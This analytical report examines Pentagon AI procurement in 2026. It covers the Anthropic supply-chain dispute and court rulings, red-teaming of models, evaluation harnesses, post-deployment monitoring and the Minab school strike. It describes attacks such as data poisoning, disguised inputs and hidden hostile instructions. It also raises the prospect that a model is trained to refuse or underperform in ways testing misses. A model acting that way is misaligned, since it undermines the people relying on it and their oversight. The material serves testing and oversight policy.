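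On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its usage limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and on March 3, Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk.

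The memo justifying the designation came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also houses the Barrier Removal Board. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, that the model could drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

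Three kinds of control are at issue here, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. The deployed model is static, and Anthropic would have to train a new one to make changes. This only partly answers Michael's point about drift, because drift can also come from changes in the enemy's behavior, which aren't the vendor's fault.

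Anthropic has control over the next version because it decides how to train it. Training can make a model refuse a task or do it badly, and a long list of test prompts may not reveal this. If a model misbehaves in one case out of 10,000, testers who run 2,302 trials have about a 21% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

The third kind is contractual. Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy or see whether the Pentagon was following it. But a commander who follows the contract may still hesitate or have to ask the company first. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

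The government's best argument combines the second and third kinds. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) points to the operational uncertainty created when the vendor of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government can decline to buy a model it dislikes, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

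### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims, including those about the designation under section 3252 of title 10. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no reasonable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was relying mainly on its lack of trust in the company. The court also noted that the record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests of each new version would fail to catch drift or hidden biases.

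On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. The majority said that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. According to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company's motives don't matter under this law. The majority also rejected the idea that the Pentagon could protect itself by keeping an old version, saying it cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

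Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring subversive and deceptive acts, and argued that the law does not apply to a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

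Neither court had to decide how well Claude performs military tasks. On assurance grounds, the Pentagon had a reasonable case for refusing a contract whose limits might complicate an operation. Its technical case against Anthropic was much weaker, because every leading vendor shapes its models' behavior through training. If the next version of a model is a security risk, the military would face a similar risk with another vendor. The 30-day deadline increases that risk, because the military would install newly trained models more often and have less time to examine each one.

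The dispute could also make vendors less candid. A company that knows its model is unreliable at some task now has reason to worry that it will seem disloyal if it says so and acts on it. The Pentagon could reduce that worry by treating disclosed weaknesses as test evidence, separate from the argument over who decides.

### From one approved vendor to eight

On May 1, 2026, after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors approved for its most classified networks from one to eight, by Kane and Chaudhry's count. This is a sensible response to the fear that one company might withdraw or change its model. If one vendor refuses a contract term, the military can turn to another.

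Alternative models are useful only if someone has tested them for the job. A team that has spent months writing instructions for one model can't assume that another will respond to them the same way. Replacing the model inside Maven would require new evidence about its target recommendations, just as retraining does. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match the longer list of alternatives.

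### Public evidence on GenAI.mil, Maven and Agent Network

The most prominent public figures for these systems measure use. More than two million people used GenAI.mil in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). This is good evidence that staff want the portal, but it does not measure how often the answers are right. The January strategy makes such figures more important because the Pentagon is to base future funding mainly on usage and "mission impact", which officials could define to include accuracy.

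The public figures on Maven measure speed. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the opening 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to produce and rank about 1,000 targets, or roughly one every 86 seconds.

When a decision aid produces recommendations quickly, the people who check them matter as much as the model. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors will miss two, while tired or overly trusting reviewers who catch 30% will miss seven. A test of the model alone would give the same result in both cases. Testers need to have officers use the system at a realistic pace, plant some bad recommendations and count how many the officers miss.

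Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. This range shows how much reliability can vary between models. The benchmark dates from 2025, so its results are a poor guide to current models, and its questions are unrelated to targeting.

Agent Network has the least public evidence and probably needs the most testing. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's priority AI projects missed their July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations, and by mid-August the Pentagon had said nothing about their status. On the same assumptions as the earlier ten-step example, an agent that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time will complete the whole chain only 61% of the time. To reach 95%, it needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Demonstrating that reliability for a single kind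 of step takes 2,302 trials without a failure.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to form a cross-functional team on AI model assessment and oversight. The team is to develop a common framework for judging models. This would make it easier to compare eight vendors' products, but the Pentagon would still need people to run the tests.

### The risks of deploying early and late

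Kane and Chaudhry argue that a rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators will learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has mapped how it fails. They also worry that officers will defer to a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates, and both reactions can occur in the same headquarters. Still, they don't want the old system back, and they say the Pentagon's removal of barriers was long overdue.

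The Pentagon replies that waiting also has risks. Its top AI officer told Graham that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", although he was responding to calls for slower AI development, not to complaints about testing. The more direct argument is that a newer model often makes fewer mistakes, so troops have to use the worse model for longer when its replacement is delayed.

Whether the Pentagon should deploy a new model at once or test it for longer can depend on how quickly users would notice a fault. Suppose staff give their current model 100,000 tasks a month and it gets 6% of them wrong. Nine out of ten new models would reduce that to 4%, but the tenth has a fault that raises it to 20%. One more month of testing would identify the faulty model. If the Pentagon deploys at once, it has a 90% chance of avoiding 2,000 errors that month and a 10% chance of adding 14,000. On average,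 deploying early prevents 400 errors if users notice the fault within a month, but causes 1,000 more errors than waiting if they take two months.

This calculation treats all errors alike, which is reasonable for memos and spreadsheets that someone will read before acting on them. It works poorly for targeting, where one error can kill people and the system may give no sign that anything went wrong. The January strategy still sets the same 30-day goal for both kinds of work.

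A better rule would let new models reach GenAI.mil within 30 days but keep the tested model in Maven until its replacement passed a test of the whole system. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to prevent companies from changing or withdrawing a system without approval, so contracting officers can cite it when they ask vendors to keep an older version available. The vendor would have to maintain a model its other customers had stopped using, and the Pentagon should expect to pay for that.

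## Who pays for and carries out red-teaming

A decision aid can pass every ordinary test and still fail once an enemy learns how to mislead it. In red-teaming, testers play the enemy to find such failures. The Pentagon has used red teams to test its own networks for more than 20 years, but its red-teaming of AI models is newer and much smaller. The terms of the purchase often determine what red teams can examine and whether anyone has to act on what they find.

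### Networks, models and operators

A cyber red team tries to enter a network, stay there unnoticed and disrupt a mission. It may never touch an AI model, whereas adversarial testing attacks the model itself. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) summarizes the main attacks from a catalog by NIST, the US standards agency. An enemy can contaminate the training data, disguise an input so that a trained model misreads it, or hide hostile instructions in text that a language model will read. One who can query a model may also extract sensitive information about its training data.

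A secure network doesn't stop all of these attacks. A decoy designed to fool a drone's target-recognition model reaches the model through the drone's camera, so the attacker doesn't have to break into any system.

Pass rates can also be misleading, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists 99% of hostile prompts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

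Red-teaming can also test how operators respond to wrong advice. Suppose officers working alone make the right call 85% of the time, and they get an AI aid that is right 90% of the time. If they accept all its good advice and correct half its mistakes, they will be right 95% of the time. If an enemy then fools the aid into being wrong 40% of the time and the officers don't change their habits, they will be right only 80% of the time, which is worse than having no aid. An attack on the model alone would reveal the aid's lower accuracy, but not whether officers notice and stop relying on it. The Department of Defense guidebook includes "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches a system's actual performance, among the things developmental testers should examine.

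### The operational test office's cyber assessments

DOT&E runs the Cyber Assessment Program, which Congress directed it to set up in fiscal 2003. The program pays for military red teams to imitate foreign hackers during major exercises. A red team may establish itself in a network before the exercise begins, as a real enemy would. Other teams try to enter a building and reach its computers. In cooperative events, the attackers share their findings with the defenders, who can fix the problems almost immediately.

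The program supported more than 70 events in fiscal 2025, compared with 45 assessments in fiscal 2021, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*. Only one of the 72 events listed for 2025 is labeled "AI/ML", though others may have involved software that contains AI. DOT&E also held three working groups that year on methods and tools for assessing AI, so it was apparently still working out how to do this.

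DOT&E says its red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. This could be because defenses have improved or because the teams lack people and tools. DOT&E says the teams need more resources, as it did in its fiscal 2023 report. Commands also tend to allow only controlled, low-impact attacks, because more damaging ones could disrupt the training the exercise is meant to provide.

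Because the office pays for these assessments, a program manager can't refuse one for lack of money. Tests that depend on a program's own budget are less certain to happen. In fiscal 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs Pentagon-wide networks, deployed a hub that helps the armed services recognize one another's user identities, but it did not intend to fund an operational test of the hub. By contrast, the office in charge of the military's electronic health records keeps paying for long-running red-team operations against its system.

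Findings probably have the most influence when the decision-maker has asked for them. When the Air Force wanted to extend a new information technology service from a few bases to the whole department, the 16th Air Force first asked the operational test office about the risks. The assessment informed the 16th Air Force commander's decision to approve the expansion.

### The crowdsourced tests of medical chatbots

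The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has run at least two crowdsourced exercises on language models. The one in spring 2024 offered participants a financial bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

The Pentagon announced the results of the later exercise in January 2025. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, had more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts use three popular language models to summarize clinical notes and give medical advice, with fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. The participants reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to demographics. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) reports that the organizers masked the models' identities to prevent bias, and that officials would say little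 more about the findings.

The total comes to about four findings per participant, but it is hard to interpret because the Pentagon did not say how many prompts the participants tried, how many findings were duplicates or how many were serious. The Pentagon also did not say which model did best.

A red team can estimate how many faults it has missed by comparing the results of two groups that work separately. Suppose one group finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second group found 12 of the first group's 40 faults, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the faults, its 30 findings imply a total of

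N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The groups found 58 different faults between them, so about 42 remain. Such estimates are usually too low, because both groups tend to find the obvious faults. The organizers could have split their 200 participants into groups to make this kind of estimate, and buyers would have learned more from it than from the raw total.

Clinicians are good at spotting dangerous medical advice but may not know how a skilled attacker would manipulate a model. The exercise also wasn't tied to a fielding decision, because both uses were only prospective. The office planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and to write a playbook so other parts of the Pentagon could run their own exercises.

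### What a red team can access

The most thorough adversarial testing requires a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Testers who have the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would most affect the answer, and can run as many trials as their computers allow. Testers who have only an interface can submit inputs and see the outputs, and the company may limit how many they submit. At a demonstration, testers might only watch the company's staff use the system.

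Suppose one prompt in 10,000 triggers a dangerous answer. Testers who choose prompts at random need about 23,000 for a 90% chance of finding one. If the company allows 1,000 a day, that takes 23 days. Skilled testers will need fewer prompts, but a strict limit still slows them.

Testing through interface access is realistic when the enemy would have no more access than that. It is less realistic for a cheap drone, because an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to extract the model and study it without time limits. The military should therefore insist on getting the weights for models it expects to lose on the battlefield.

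The table compares red-teaming under the procurement structures covered so far. A program can fit several rows. For example, a venture-backed company may sell under an OTA on a rapid pathway.

| Structure | Who commissions the red team | Access | Do findings bind the fielding decision? | Who pays for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus development | Program office and military testers; operational test office for its own cyber assessments | Usually the whole system; weights and training data if the contract requires delivery. **Not public:** how often AI red teams get weights | No. Major programs need a test report before full-rate production, but not a good result | Mostly the government; the company bears a share under an incentive fee |
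| OTA | Whoever the agreement names; military security officials can also review the system | Whatever the two sides negotiate. **Not public:** model access in the Army's command network | Only if the agreement says so, though an official can refuse authority to operate | Depends on the agreement. **Not public:** who paid for the command network's fixes |
| Venture-backed product | The company before a sale; the buyer in its own trials | Often the finished product or a demonstration | Only if the order depends on the trial, as in Germany. **Not public:** whether Germany's trial includes attacks on the AI | The company before a sale; the contract decides afterward |
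| Rapid pathways | Program office and military testers | Depends on the contract | No general rule; on the urgent pathway some tests can wait until after fielding | Depends on the contract |
| Commercial AI model | The vendor for its own tests; the Pentagon and cloud providers for military versions | At least prompts and answers. **Not public:** whether government testers can examine the weights | **Not public:** the pass mark, if there is one | The vendor if it retrains the model. **Not public:** whether contracts require this |

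A refusal of authority to operate comes closest to being a binding result in the table, but that decision concerns security risk, not whether a decoy can fool a model. The Pentagon's developmental test office, DTE&A, says results from its cyber tests should "inform" acquisition and authorization decisions, which leaves officials free to accept the risk. The operational test office, DOT&E, has more power before a test than after it. In fiscal 2025 it rejected one test plan and one test master plan because the programs had too few resources to validate their simulations.

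Fixed-price contracts are also particularly prone to disputes over who pays to fix the flaws a red team finds. Suppose a red team discovers that a cheap disguise fools a drone's target-recognition model, and retraining the model would cost $5 million. The government would pay under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, but under a fixed-price contract the company would pay only if the contract required resistance to that kind of disguise. Often it doesn't, because a good red team looks for attacks that nobody thought to list in the requirements. The government could avoid some of these disputes by setting aside money for red-team repairs when it signs the contract.

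### Licenses and secrecy

A red team also needs the legal right to run the system. Courtney points out that a commercial license can restrict a model to particular programs, users or computing environments. Testers from another service may therefore need new permission even though the Pentagon has already paid for the model. Older contracts that define the government's rights in terms of one service's program can cause the same problem.

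Test results don't transfer easily either. In an example from Courtney, the Air Force has certified an AI that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers aren't required even to look at the Air Force's evidence. Some retesting makes sense because a ship is a different environment, but the Navy could at least reuse a list of attacks that worked.

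Classification limits who can do the testing. A red team working with real intelligence needs cleared staff and secure rooms, which excludes most academic specialists. Fictional cases can avoid this problem, as they avoided the privacy problem of using real patient data in the medical exercise, but they may lack whatever makes the real data difficult.

Secrecy also makes the Pentagon's conclusions hard to check. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, argues that four commercial models the Pentagon was adopting would probably not meet the usual defense thresholds for critical military uses. Khlaaf relied on public information and evaluation results, which are a reasonable basis for doubt but can't show how the models did in the government's own tests.

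The Pentagon has good reason not to publish working attacks, but it could publish how many attacks a red team tried, what share succeeded, and what share of the serious faults the program fixed. An enemy would learn very little from those figures.

### The 2026 evaluation solicitation

On March 11, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office for buying commercial technology) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common system for testing AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) describes the two parts of the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT. One is a set of benchmarks based on government work, from unclassified to top secret. The other is a "harness", software that connects to any vendor's model, runs the tests and scores the results, including on networks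 with no outside connection.

The harness must support automated red-teaming with hostile prompts and known attack patterns. It must also simulate poor communications and let experts compare people, AI and human-AI teams. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the agencies want to know whether a human-AI team does better than either one alone. The harness must not systematically favor any vendor or type of model.

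This would solve some of the problems for individual programs. A program office could run an existing set of attacks without hiring its own red team, and repeat them whenever a vendor released a new model. The government would also set the criteria, so vendors couldn't choose only the tests that suit them. The solicitation calls for benchmarks that resist gaming.

But automated attacks mostly find known kinds of weaknesses, so human red teams would still have to look for new kinds and add them to the system. A harness that connects through a standard interface may also miss faults that testers could find with access to the model's weights. Neither DefenseScoop nor Peck describes a rule requiring a model to pass such tests before the military can use it.

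The agencies gave companies 13 days to respond. Under DIU's published general terms, this type of solicitation can lead to a prototype OTA, and companies normally pay to prepare their own full proposals. If an OTA is awarded, the agencies should use it to secure rights to the benchmarks and scoring methods. Otherwise, they could end up depending on one supplier to test all the others.

Earlier, in 2022, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center announced agreements with 79 companies to supply AI testing, each worth up to $15 million. The agreements came with a matrix to help program offices plan for intellectual property. They made testing faster to buy, but program offices could still choose not to buy it.

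Two research projects are developing better methods. The Army is paying Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, for a prototype called GUARD that is meant to detect unpredictable AI behavior, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wants its SABER program to build an AI red team that would serve as a model and repeatedly attack AI-enabled ground and air systems in realistic exercises. The Pentagon already has an instruction that defines the authority of cyber red teams and how it checks their qualifications, according to ExecutiveGov. SABER could help establish what an AI red team needs to be able to do.

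### The AI security framework and Courtney's proposals

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. According to Courtney, section 1512 lists the threats the policy must address, including tampering with models, hostile prompts and attacks through suppliers. Section 1513 calls for a security framework that extends existing rules, among them the certification program for contractors' cybersecurity. A separate team must produce the common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027.

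Extending the contractor rules would make companies responsible for part of the security work. Under a cost-plus contract, the government would probably reimburse much of the expense. A startup would have to pay for that work before its first sale, and a commercial vendor with millions of civilian customers might decide that military business isn't worth the added work.

Courtney's main criticism is that this security work is separate from the operational test office's 2024 manual. A system could do well in operational tests and still be easy to attack. Courtney wants adversarial testing to be a mandatory part of testing every AI model the military acquires, with the results recorded alongside the model's ordinary performance.

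This is a good idea, although the gap is narrower for autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 already requires evidence that they work against enemies who adapt. Decision aids and chatbots are less well covered. Red-teaming only at the model stage is not enough, because some attacks become possible only when a program connects the model to email, documents or other software. The red team should test again after that connection and after each major retraining.

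A requirement to red-team a system does not by itself require a good result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also recommends red-teaming before deployment, along with standard safety thresholds during procurement. A threshold written into a contract could make the findings binding and settle in advance which faults the vendor must repair.

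Courtney would match the amount of checking to the risk. Office chatbots and summarizers would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools for intelligence analysis or logistics would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's certification. Targeting software and autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case. This makes more sense than a single 30-day goal for everything, but the categories should depend on how people use a model rather than the type of product. When the medical exercise tested a chatbot and a summarizer, clinicians found hundreds of potential problems that a quick automated scan might well have missed.

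The certification board would also have a conflict of interest. Its chair would be the Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office has to get new models into use within 30 days. Courtney adds that if the board missed its deadlines during its first 18 months, certification would return to the individual services. That would discourage delay, but it would also pressure the board to approve a model before a red team had finished.

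The proposal for an inventory of AI components has fewer drawbacks. Each model would come with a record of its training data, the outside models it builds on, its software, its red-team results and the government's rights to each part. If someone discovered that an attacker had tampered with a popular public model, the Pentagon could quickly find every system that used it. Red teams could use the inventory to decide where to look, though it wouldn't show whether a component was safe. Vendors of commercial models are likely to resist describing their training data in detail.

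Courtney also wants contracts to let every part of the Pentagon use, modify, test and redeploy a model, and accepts that this would deter some vendors. A right to test alone would be easier to obtain and enough for a red team.

Courtney doesn't estimate what any of this would cost and acknowledges that as a limitation. Congress would have to write mandatory adversarial testing into law to keep the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it.

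## Monitoring after deployment

A red team's findings apply to the version of the system it tested. Monitoring shows whether they still hold as the system's behavior drifts or the company retrains it.

Monitoring a deployed system requires a log of its inputs, its recommendations and which version was running. Someone has to find out what the right answer was in at least some of those cases. The results need a baseline for comparison, usually from operational testing, and a threshold at which a decline requires action. An official needs the authority to withdraw the system, and troops need something to use in its place. Programs on the software pathway have to choose their own threshold, because the guidance that Lugo and Davis reviewed doesn't set one.

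### How many checked outcomes reveal a decline

Suppose a model identified vehicles correctly 90% of the time in testing, and its users want to know if that falls to 80%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm while accuracy is still 90%, and they want an 80% chance of noticing a real fall to 80% (the test's power). The number of checked outcomes they need is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

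where p₀ is the old accuracy, p₁ is the new one, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the bell curve that match the 5% and 80% targets. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, this gives [(0.494 + 0.337) / 0.1]², or about 69.

In 69 outcomes, the users should expect about seven errors if accuracy has not changed and 14 if it has fallen to 80%. They would raise the alarm at 11 or 12 errors.

Smaller declines take many more outcomes to detect, about 250 for a fall from 90% to 85%. The formula also treats the 90% baseline as exactly known. If that baseline comes from a test of limited size, the users need about 157 outcomes from before the change and 157 from after it. If they repeat the check every month on new data, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the first alarm should probably lead to a closer look instead of an immediate withdrawal.

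### Why combat supplies few of them

US forces used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran, and the campaign hit 13,000 targets in its first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Sixty-nine is about half a percent of that total, so there were plenty of strikes to check.

It is hard to learn whether each of a deployed model's outputs was correct. A strike often destroys the evidence, the site is in enemy territory, and nobody goes back to look for vehicles the model missed. Confirmation can also come late. In early 2024 a US Central Command official said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, notes that up to three civilians reportedly died and that the Pentagon admitted one casualty in a review it released quietly much later.

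The cases that get checked may be unrepresentative. Suppose a system makes 100 identifications, 90 of them correct. If investigators check half of the mistakes, because wrong strikes attract journalists, but only a tenth of the correct identifications, they will check five mistakes and nine correct identifications, and the system will look 64% accurate. If the mistakes stay hidden instead, it will look almost perfect.

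The military's main source of known outcomes is battle damage assessment, which has three stages. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, explains that the first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. This stage probably matters most for judging a targeting aid, because a missile can hit the intended building even if that building should never have been on the target list.

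An army could get a fairer sample by choosing 69 recommendations at random and having separate analysts check them against fresh imagery, which would take 138 hours at two hours each. This would detect a general decline but would probably miss a rare, terrible error. If one target in 1,000 is a school, a random sample of 69 has a 7% chance of including one. Finding that kind of error requires checking every target against current records of schools and hospitals.

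### Fielding as a decision that expires

Monitoring is harder for AI agents, which choose their own steps and may remember earlier work. Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They found eight assumptions behind those practices and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption behind established tests | How an agent weakens it |
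|---|---|
| Testers can divide behavior into classes and sample each one | It combines its tools into actions nobody listed |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It decides which sources to consult |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | It can gain new tools and subagents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so early differences grow |
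| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behavior without a new version |
| The objective stays the same | It breaks goals into smaller ones and reorders them |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free-form text that no specification covers |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene | Delegation and speed leave less time to do so |

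The fifth assumption matters most for monitoring. In one scenario, an agent maintains a picture of nearby ships for a naval task group. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits the agent's guesses along with its observations and can't tell which is which. The usual rules don't require a new test because the software version hasn't changed.

Richard and colleagues conclude that fielding such a system should be a "continuing act". The evidence for it would expire under set conditions, and a named owner would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. For example, an approval might lapse after 90 days, or as soon as the agent gained access to a new database.

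A program could check whether a fielded agent's behavior has changed since certification by keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and periodically running it on a sample of live inputs. If the two diverge, the fielded agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause. The program would still need to check both against known outcomes, because a change in enemy tactics may make them wrong in the same way. The frozen copy also provides a fixed baseline for detecting slow decline. If a monitor compares each month only with the one before, it can miss accuracy falling by one point a month.

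If approvals expire in wartime, a commander could lose a useful tool in the middle of a battle because paperwork was late, and officials who feared this might renew every approval automatically. It might be better to limit the agent to a narrower job until someone renewed the approval. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how much change should trigger a new test or a withdrawal.

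Their argument rests on public documents, so classified programs may already do better. They inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and did not test any agents. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints and are untested in military command. They did not assess how to restore the last assumption, about human supervision. They excluded older machine learning and chat models that keep no context, so their conclusions fit the Pentagon's planned Agent Network better than an image classifier.

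### Logs, updates and retests under each structure

A military can monitor a deployed system only if it still has rights to the data after the original tests end. Few relevant contracts are public, so the table shows the usual pattern, and individual agreements may differ.

| Structure | Who holds the logs | Who may update | Who must retest | Which budget pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus development, then a sustainment contract | The government, if the contract requires the company to record and deliver them | The company, with the program office's approval | The service's operational testers, if an upgrade materially changes performance | Maintenance money for upkeep, development money for improvements |
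| Prototype OTA | Whoever the agreement names | The company while the agreement lasts | Whoever the agreement names; possibly nobody after it ends | Development money, until the prototype project ends |
| Venture-backed product with remote updates | Often the company, through its telemetry | The company, within limits the buyer sets | The company by its own standards; the buyer if the contract or a weapons policy requires it | The company's margin or a support fee |
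| Model subscription | The Pentagon or the company running the platform | The vendor makes new versions; the government decides when to install them | Cloud providers and the Pentagon for the model; no clear public rule for the whole system | Usually operating money for the subscription; tests need their own funding |

Under a sustainment contract, the government keeps paying a company that knows the system, so someone is available to investigate a decline in performance. Recording problems is often the weak point. F-35 pilots, for example, had to report restarts by hand. A program funded only for maintenance or only for development might also be unable to pay for a fix that is ready. Restoring a model from 80% accuracy to 90% looks like maintenance, while raising it from 90% to 93% looks like development, even though engineers may do the same retraining in both cases. Congress has let some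 software programs use a single budget for both.

A prototype OTA can end before the government has a usable baseline. Troops who check ten outcomes a month during an 11-month project will have 110 at the end, fewer than the 157 in the calculation above. Because the prototype may stay with the unit after the engineers leave, the agreement should require the company to hand over its logs and test data before the last payment. Any production contract has to restate the right to retest.

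An advantage of company-held telemetry is that the company can combine data from every customer. Seven outcomes are too few to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, but ten units that each check seven have 70 between them. The company can then send a repair to the whole fleet, but a faulty update would spread just as widely, so a buyer should insist on trying each update on a few drones first. The bigger problem is that the company holds the figures that will influence its next sale. A buyer that receives the same raw data at the same time doesn't have to rely on the company's summary.

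Under a subscription, the Pentagon can see how its staff use Claude, but only Anthropic can retrain it, and the court in the dispute over vendor control found that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. If Claude starts misreading a type of radar, a government employee has to notice, describe the fault without revealing secrets, and persuade Anthropic to fix it. The contract should name that employee's office and give the vendor a deadline to respond.

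### The Minab school strike

The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows why these records matter. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) says the strike, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, was the deadliest reported in the US-Israeli campaign. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, but a UN mission counted 157 deaths.

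The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. Cohen's sources say that within a week, the first two stages of battle damage assessment pointed to a US strike. The Washington Post (2026) separately confirmed that the initial investigation appeared to reach the same conclusion.

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times reported that satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International show a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. The block still contained naval buildings, which Just Security describes as a lawful target, so an old record of the site could have correctly identified those buildings but not the school.

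Most accounts of what caused the Minab school strike come from anonymous officials, and they largely agree that the intelligence was out of date. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because military systems didn't share it. CNN's sources say senior commanders also bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

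If that is right, one form of monitoring worked, because the platform detected that its data was old and warned its users. The last of the five requirements failed because the people with authority to stop the strikes were also in a hurry to supply targets. A better drift detector would not have fixed this, since they could have bypassed its warnings too.

### What is known about the role of AI

The accounts differ most on the role of AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign. Their statements don't establish what Maven did at Minab. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school there as a target.

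Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the strike on people working with old information. Later reports described a larger role for AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation cited rushed targeting and excessive reliance on Maven as well as old intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026). Another account of the unreleased review adds that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

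The companies have said little that would settle the matter. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). It is plausible that he didn't know, since the company can't see military prompts.

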